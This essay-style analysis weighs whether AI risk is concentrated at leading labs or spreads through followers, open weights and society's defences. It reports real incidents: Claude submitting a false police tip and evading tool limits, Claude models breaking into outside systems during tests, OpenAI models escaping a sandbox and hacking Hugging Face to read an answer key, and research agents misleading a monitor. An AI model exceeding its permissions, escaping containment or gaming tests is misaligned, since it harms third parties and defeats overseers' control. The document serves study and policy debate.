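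On that timetable, one company might have AI that does the work of thousands of tireless expert researchers several months before any follower does. Most of the risk of losing control of AI could then depend on what two or three companies do in a single year. Money spent building up safety teams at followers might arrive too late to affect that risk.

The forecast changed quickly, which is a reason for some caution. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, their expectations had hardly moved. Even the model settings of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They now think AI is speeding up progress that much, mainly because of METR's assessment. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the overall acceleration were right and AI caused 80% of it, AI would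 be speeding up progress by only about 1.3 times. However, the group's other methods don't all depend on METR, and they mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). An intelligence explosion is a sharp rise in capability caused by AI rapidly improving AI. Erdil puts the chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge.

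If Erdil's median is right, followers have more than a decade to pass every level of capability that looks dangerous today, and today's leaders might no longer be ahead by then. Misuse could cause harm over many more years, and a lead of a few months would matter less. But a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is still large enough to justify a great deal of safety work at the companies where it would start.

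Fast progress also makes followers' models more dangerous if defences don't speed up. In the invented example, tripling the pace raises the leader's margin over the defences from 6 points to 18, and the followers' margin from 2 points to 6. The followers' margin is then above the 5 points needed to escape control. So an explosion would make the leading labs the most urgent place to work on safety, but it would still be unsafe to ignore everyone else.

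Theft could eliminate the leading labs' lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a leading lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. This is another argument for spending on safety at the leading labs, because securing the weights there also keeps them from people who would use them carelessly. But the forecasters think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown rather than concluding that larger safety budgets would be enough.

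### Accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes failures at a leading lab in unusual detail. Anthropic found that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

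In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It also claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

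The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. The police first heard of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. It is changing its training to make this less likely, and has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

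Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in four earlier incidents, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in these tests.

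One explanation is that Claude believed its instructions. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos 5 by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. But Anthropic also found that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

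After these incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also paused some training, and the teams it had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

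These accidents are weaker evidence for the view than they seem. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and sending a false tip through a web form doesn't require frontier capability. Many followers' models could do the same. Leading labs may have more accidents on record partly because they run huge numbers of tests and look for accidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four break-ins, but nobody can search the transcripts of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

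The behaviour of Mythos 5 is better evidence, since hacking real systems does take considerable skill and the model continued after hints that the harm might be real. But the break-ins happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, which are part of safety work. More testing at the leading labs creates more opportunities for such accidents unless the labs also spend more on containing their tests.

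### How concentrated computing power is

The leading labs don't control nearly all the world's AI chips, which makes it harder to believe that they carry nearly all the risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

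Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In its main scenario, the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation. OpenAI had around 1.7 million, Anthropic probably had a little over a million, and Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million. Together, these three leading labs accounted for roughly 30% of the total. The estimates are tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for tasks such as choosing what appears in people's feeds.

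| Developer | Estimated computing at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total in operation | About 16 million |

Some of the other half of the world's computing power runs recommendation systems, image generators, biology models and copies of open-weight models for paying customers, so not all of it is in the hands of rivals. Still, its more than 8 million H100 equivalents would in principle be enough for at least four more companies the size of OpenAI, if the owners of the chips wanted that. The leading labs therefore cannot count on a chip shortage to keep everyone else behind.

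The leading labs' share of the world's computing power may grow. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's total and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that chip production could support it for long. Anthropic is also growing by using a follower's chips, having agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

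The concentration of computing power supports the view that the leading labs carry most of the risk more strongly for loss of control than for misuse. A lab needs enormous numbers of chips to run thousands of AI systems doing research at once, so the danger of AI that rapidly improves itself is greatest where the chips are. Someone who wants a model's help with one attack needs only a few chips, which they can rent for an afternoon.

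### When followers reach the same level

The main objection is that misuse depends on an absolute level of capability, which labs behind the leaders also reach. The leading labs may have carried most of the risk when a dangerous capability was new, but they no longer do if their models refuse harmful requests and another lab's model complies.

Supporters of the view can reply that by then software companies may have used a leading model to fix many of the flaws it can find, leaving fewer targets for a follower's model with the same skill. The leading models will meanwhile be capable of harder attacks, so they will again pose the greatest threat. In the terms used above, the defences come before the followers' models whenever *d* is smaller than *f*.

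This reply is somewhat persuasive for hacking, provided that people install the fixes. It is much less persuasive for biology, where defence may be harder even with better models. It also leaves out the effect of safeguards. If a leading lab stops criminals from using its model, the first one they can freely use will be a follower's, and the threat from criminals will change when that model arrives.

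A safe leading system might also help with loss of control. It could watch networks for unsupervised AI agents, help hosts shut them down, and test other developers' models for hidden dangers. This is the best reason to think that a leading lab's safety work protects people from models it did not build. But the system would have to be trustworthy itself and arrive before unsafe systems became too strong for it. Governments, hosts and other companies would also have to give it access to what it was supposed to protect. A lab that falls behind because it has been careful can still build a safe system, but that system may not be able to contain the leader's.

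## The view that safety spreads along with capability

If other developers copied a leading lab's safety work, the lab could also protect people from those developers' models without building anything to contain them. The invented example of a leader and ten followers assumed that nothing the leader learned about safety helped anyone else. People who expect safety to spread reject that assumption. They argue that the labs' budgets understate the world's safety effort, because other developers can reuse a lab's discoveries and because published weights let outsiders do safety work that no lab's budget includes.

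### Knowledge that others can copy

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and its owner cannot easily keep people from using it. Published safety research fits that description. Spillover is the share of one developer's safety effort that also lowers the risk from other developers' models. The larger the spillover, the less it matters who pays for the research.

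Training methods and tests can both spread this way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) draws on examples of each. One is direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Another is Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model through staged conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. A developer without a safety team can use either for little more than the cost of computing.

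Safety filters can spread too. In August 2026 Mistral, which has no published safety framework, released the weights of a filter called Shieldstral under a permissive licence. Most filters have a fixed list of harms built in, so a company with different rules has to retrain them. With Shieldstral, the company writes its rule as a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether a message promotes violence. The software scores how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", and the company chooses the cut-off. A cybersecurity firm and a mental-health service can therefore use the same filter with different rules.

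Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes how the company built its Shieldstral filter partly from public safety datasets, whose conflicting labels it converted to a single format. Mistral also had a language model rewrite harmless text to break one rule but not a very similar one, which taught the filter to tell the rules apart. The company reports that Shieldstral matches competing open filters up to seven times its size. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so most businesses could afford it.

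### AI agents that repair other developers' models

Safety knowledge may also become cheaper to produce. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models from several developers, including Alibaba, Meta and Google. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong
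- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into a harmful answer
- obedience to instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how somebody measures success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model with each approved method for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

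The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap to the maximum score of 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so excelling at one test was not enough. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

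For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models behaved better in almost all of Petri's staged conversations. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in Z.ai's GLM-4-32B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, two older and larger models from followers.

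Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in model charges, compared with $150 for a researcher. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 plus the hire of the chips.

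The agents relied heavily on other people's published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single trial, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. Chen and colleagues have also published their own code and tests.

They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder job of creating training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% in Petri's conversations, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples. If that result holds more widely, followers could fix many familiar failures for very little money.

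The main limit is that all ten failures had ready-made tests. Agents need a test score to improve on, so the method offers little help with failures that are new or very rare. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method could have damaged abilities they didn't measure. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a lucky score, but eight involved misleading the monitor. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

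Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry that when research is hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A lab would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Using AI to check the work may not help much. Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), argue that it creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. That concern applies to Chen and colleagues' monitor, which ran on the same model as the agents it checked.

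### What openness adds

Open weights may also attract safety workers whom no leading lab employs. Catalini and colleagues give an economic reason to value these workers. AI keeps making tasks cheaper to carry out, but checking the results takes human time, which stays scarce. Companies therefore have an incentive to use unchecked work, while everyone else bears part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of checking AI as a public good. They present open source as a choice between distributed verification, in which many people do the checking, and tail risk, the small chance of a very large harm.

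In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how universities, regulators and customers can help check an open-weight model. These groups can compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use, and study its internal workings, which a closed model's developer usually keeps private. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights.

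Closed models hinder some research even when their developers mean well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters. Developers also retire closed models regularly, which prevents others from repeating old experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents could not have retrained the small models without access to the weights. But publishing weights does not ensure that anyone will scrutinise them. Answering some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

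Large companies now back some of this outside work. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM and Dell to build open defensive tools, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. Mistral was another founding member. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in August the alliance released guidelines and open tools for securing AI agents. A count of the leading labs' safety budgets would not include any of this spending.

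Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models can stop one flaw from causing failures everywhere. When many products depend on a single model, they can all fail in the same way. Similarly, the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws were so serious because much of the world used chips from Intel or based on ARM designs. Businesses can customise open models more thoroughly than closed ones, so their products may vary more. However, Tse and colleagues note that a large share of products may also be built on a few popular open models. A flaw in one of these models can remain after customisation, and each business then has to install the fix itself, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once.

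Like Mistral, other supporters of openness see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" by revenue and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, SiliconANGLE reported. The essay *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses part of the AI safety field of stoking fear to obtain favourable regulation. Even if some companies have that motive, their warnings could still be correct.

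The danger of depending on a few suppliers is easier to demonstrate. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's hacking safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A hospital or power company that relied on one of those models could have suddenly lost access to it. Open weights protect users against this, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce the power of the few companies that supply the chips.

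### The marginal-risk test

How much danger does an open model add? Kapoor and colleagues answer with the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it just as well. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
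2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences or improve old ones.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. One was the use of open models to find software flaws. They noted that automated tools for this had long been available to attackers, while companies had layered defences and paid outsiders to report problems. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same technology. They therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

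Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk to be considerable and pointing to real victims. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models made them much easier for people without editing skills, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. The models could run on a phone, so restricting them was no longer practical. Websites could remove the pictures, but people could still share them through private and encrypted channels.

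Six of the seven earlier studies examined had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. Those six studies had not established how much open models added to the dangers they described, though the dangers themselves may still be real.

The low rating for software flaws is out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. AISI has since found open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The test is still useful, but its result depends on the baseline. If Kapoor and colleagues' method compares each new model with the latest ones already available, ten releases might each add little but together add a lot. Anthropic's idea of comparing new models with a world whose best AI dates from 2023 avoids this problem.

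Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. Tse and colleagues offer more guidance on that decision. They want open models to face stricter limits on dangerous capability than closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw published weights. They consider who might misuse the model, what it can do, where people will run it, and how well society can cope. They leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, with access depending on how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

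### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to help investigate the breach. Supporters of openness cite this use as evidence for their view.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It used versions that refused fewer hacking requests. It also left out the classifiers that block such requests in public use, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test environment had no direct internet access and that the models could install software packages only through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then worked out that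 Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

The models uploaded a dataset that ran commands on a Hugging Face server when the server processed it. They gathered login credentials there and spread to several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they then reached the production database and read the answer key. They had broken into two companies' systems to cheat on a test. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered any public model. OpenAI later discovered that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

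Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, and the company identified its own models as the source five days later. It then shut down and encrypted the prototype, reported the flaw in the intermediary server's software, and tightened security on its infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat.

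According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. To find out what the intruder had done, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. But the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the provider's safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

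The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours work that usually takes days, and no attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. After OpenAI's admission, he concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". According to The Next Web, he says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models.

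Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, so the defence that worked for Hugging Face in July might be out of date before a hospital installs it. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse to process malicious code, and that would help a criminal just as much.

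The breach supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. During an attack, investigators need a capable model that will not lock them out, and they may not want to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed labs could meet part of the need by approving investigators in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. Small organisations may struggle either way, since they lack Hugging Face's engineers and computers.

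Sacks concluded more broadly that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. But he wrote this before OpenAI revealed that the intruders were American models with some of their restrictions removed.

### Knowledge that followers don't use

Freely available safety research helps only if developers use it. They have to read it, adapt it to a new model, run the tests and delay the launch if the results are bad. A developer that is behind may prefer to spend that time catching up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified technology race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also responded to what their opponents had done. Companies have more at stake than the players did, but they face a similar temptation.

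Labs behind the frontier sometimes delay releases for safety work. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Monitoring that runs on a host's servers does not come with downloaded weights. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running open models on one's own hardware, on general cloud services, and on services that specialise in hosting models. The specialised services know which models their customers use and could help a developer watch for misuse, but someone planning a crime can run the model elsewhere. Mistral's Shieldstral filter has a similar limit. *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that users must run the filter themselves, so it protects only those who choose to install it.

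Closed models also have serious weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. But developers of closed models can patch them for everyone. Tse and colleagues warn that users of open models can weaken the safeguards by accident, since further training sometimes does this even when the data is harmless.

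Spillover should therefore do more to prevent accidents, which businesses already want to avoid, than to prevent misuse.

### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

Developers who adopt new safety methods may not end up safer. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer a tool for exploring why. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, from the group that helped build it, introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to make most AI systems safe, and every company learns about it, but several years later the systems are just as risky as before.

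The model assumes that companies can trade safety for performance. A breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. A company can then keep performance the same and face less risk, or accept more risk to build something more capable. Drivers who wear seat belts may likewise drive faster, but they usually keep some of the added safety. AI companies may lose all of it, because each fears that a rival will use the breakthrough to get ahead.

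An invented example, simpler than Trager and colleagues' model, shows how this can happen. Two identical companies each choose a level of performance, *p*. A company's chance of causing a disaster is *k* × *p*, and better safety knowledge lowers *k*. Its chance of winning the market equals its share of the two companies' combined performance, but it collects the prize only if it avoids causing a disaster. The first company therefore chooses *p*₁ to maximise:

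*p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) × (1 − *kp*₁)

The second company does the same with *p*₂. Neither can gain by changing its choice when *kp* = 1/3 for both. Each company then accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster, whatever the value of *k*. If researchers halve *k*, both companies double their performance and the risk stays the same.

The outcome changes when companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where further improvement costs too much. Suppose the boundary is 80 points. The table compares companies that weigh the risk in this way with companies that ignore it and always raise performance as far as they can.

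| Risk per point of performance | Companies that weigh the risk | Companies that ignore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 points, 33% risk | 80 points, 80% risk |
| 0.5% | 67 points, 33% risk | 80 points, 40% risk |
| 0.25% | 80 points, 20% risk | 80 points, 20% risk |
| 0.125% | 80 points, 10% risk | 80 points, 10% risk |

The first halving of *k* doesn't reduce the risk from companies that weigh it, but halves the risk from those that ignore it. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies aren't safety-conscious, because such companies are already at the boundary. This is encouraging about followers that care little about safety and have too few chips to go faster. But the example assumes that they adopt the new method, and a company that ignores risk has little reason to do so unless the method costs almost nothing or comes with software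 it already uses. The boundary will also move as computing gets cheaper.

In some versions of Trager and colleagues' model, a safety breakthrough increases total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a related model to examine subsidies. Cheaper computing can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can reduce it.

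## The view that society should prepare before followers catch up

Better safety methods protect people only if AI developers use them. Some researchers would therefore put more effort into defences that don't depend on developers, such as patched software, screened DNA orders and hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leading labs do, and want society to prepare in the months before followers catch up.

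### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. These proposals involve tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to attack power grids or make bioweapons, but thinks permanent restrictions would fail and threaten people's freedom.

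The argument depends on what a policy tries to control. A "frontier target" is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and only a few companies with enormous computing clusters can train such models. A "fixed-capability target" is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Because of the access effect, each fixed level gets cheaper to reach, so a government trying to restrict it would have to watch more people every year.

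Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could track the material at first, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even the real effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

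Toner calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer, which starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. Trials that measure how much a model helps people make bioweapons contribute to such forecasts. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

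Both methods still depend on the leading labs to test their models and keep the most dangerous ones private for a while. Toner also limits the argument to misuse, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

Some governments seem to have accepted that hacking ability will spread. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to act. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities in benign hands.

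### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to look for such defences. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, then ask where society could intervene between a harmful use of AI and its consequences. In their main example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets into its systems and sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state.

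- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can threaten prosecution.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with colleagues' approval.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once an attempt has succeeded. If the company has put misleading documents on its servers, the foreign state cannot be sure which of the stolen ones to trust.

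Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three other threats:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | Make election interference a crime | Detect and label AI-made content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and patch flaws | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |
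| AI making high-stakes decisions without effective oversight | Limit automation in some roles until systems have proved trustworthy | Audit decisions before acting on them | Take harmful AI systems out of those roles |

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. Expected yearly loss is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year on an industry, 10% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their own factor by 30%, the loss falls to about $17 million, whereas any one of them alone would cut it only to $35 million.

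### Counting these defences as safety effort

A hospital's backup generator and a programmer's work fixing a flaw can both reduce the risk from every developer's models, though neither appears in an AI lab's budget. Counting such defences changes the comparison between safety effort and total risk. In the earlier invented example, a leader that had spent $300 million on safety and ten followers that had spent nothing posed a combined yearly risk of 5.25%. If all of that risk comes from misuse, and society's defences stop one attack in five whichever model the attacker uses, total risk falls by 1.05 percentage points, to 4.2%. The leader could remove at most 0.25 points by spending more on its own models. With these defences, an eleventh follower would add 0.4 points instead of 0.5.

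In the same example, another $300 million divided among the followers reduced total risk by 0.94 points. Spending that money on society's defences instead would reduce risk more if it stopped at least 18% of attacks. No one knows whether $300 million could buy that much protection, and the answer surely differs between hacking and biology.

Counting the full cost of society's defences would be a mistake, though, because hospitals bought generators and software companies patched flaws long before anyone worried about AI. If risk from AI is growing, we need to know how much those defences improve in response, and most of their existing cost is little help in measuring that.

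### Project Glasswing

Software security has the best records of how defenders use a preparation window. AISI calls this window "preparation time" and, in mid-2026, estimated it at four to seven months for hacking.

Anthropic tried to use this time by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to defenders but not to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

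In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Some developers came close sooner. In the same month as Mythos Preview, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios, Z.ai reported in August that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 among the models it tested on a benchmark for building attacks on real flaws. This is a single benchmark run by the developer itself, but the result suggests that defenders shouldn't count on having the full 12 months.

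*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them rose more than intended and its benchmark score more than doubled. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access before it published the weights. This shows that a follower can also run something like Glasswing, though Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners little time.

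Early access helps the chosen organisations first, and it helps others only if those organisations fix shared software or pass on warnings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in May that no contract should restrict anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme that security teams can apply to join. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the programme's three levels of access. In a test on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users and 46 for teams approved only for defensive work. They blocked none for teams approved to attack systems with the owner's permission, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for those teams.

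### How many flaws got fixed

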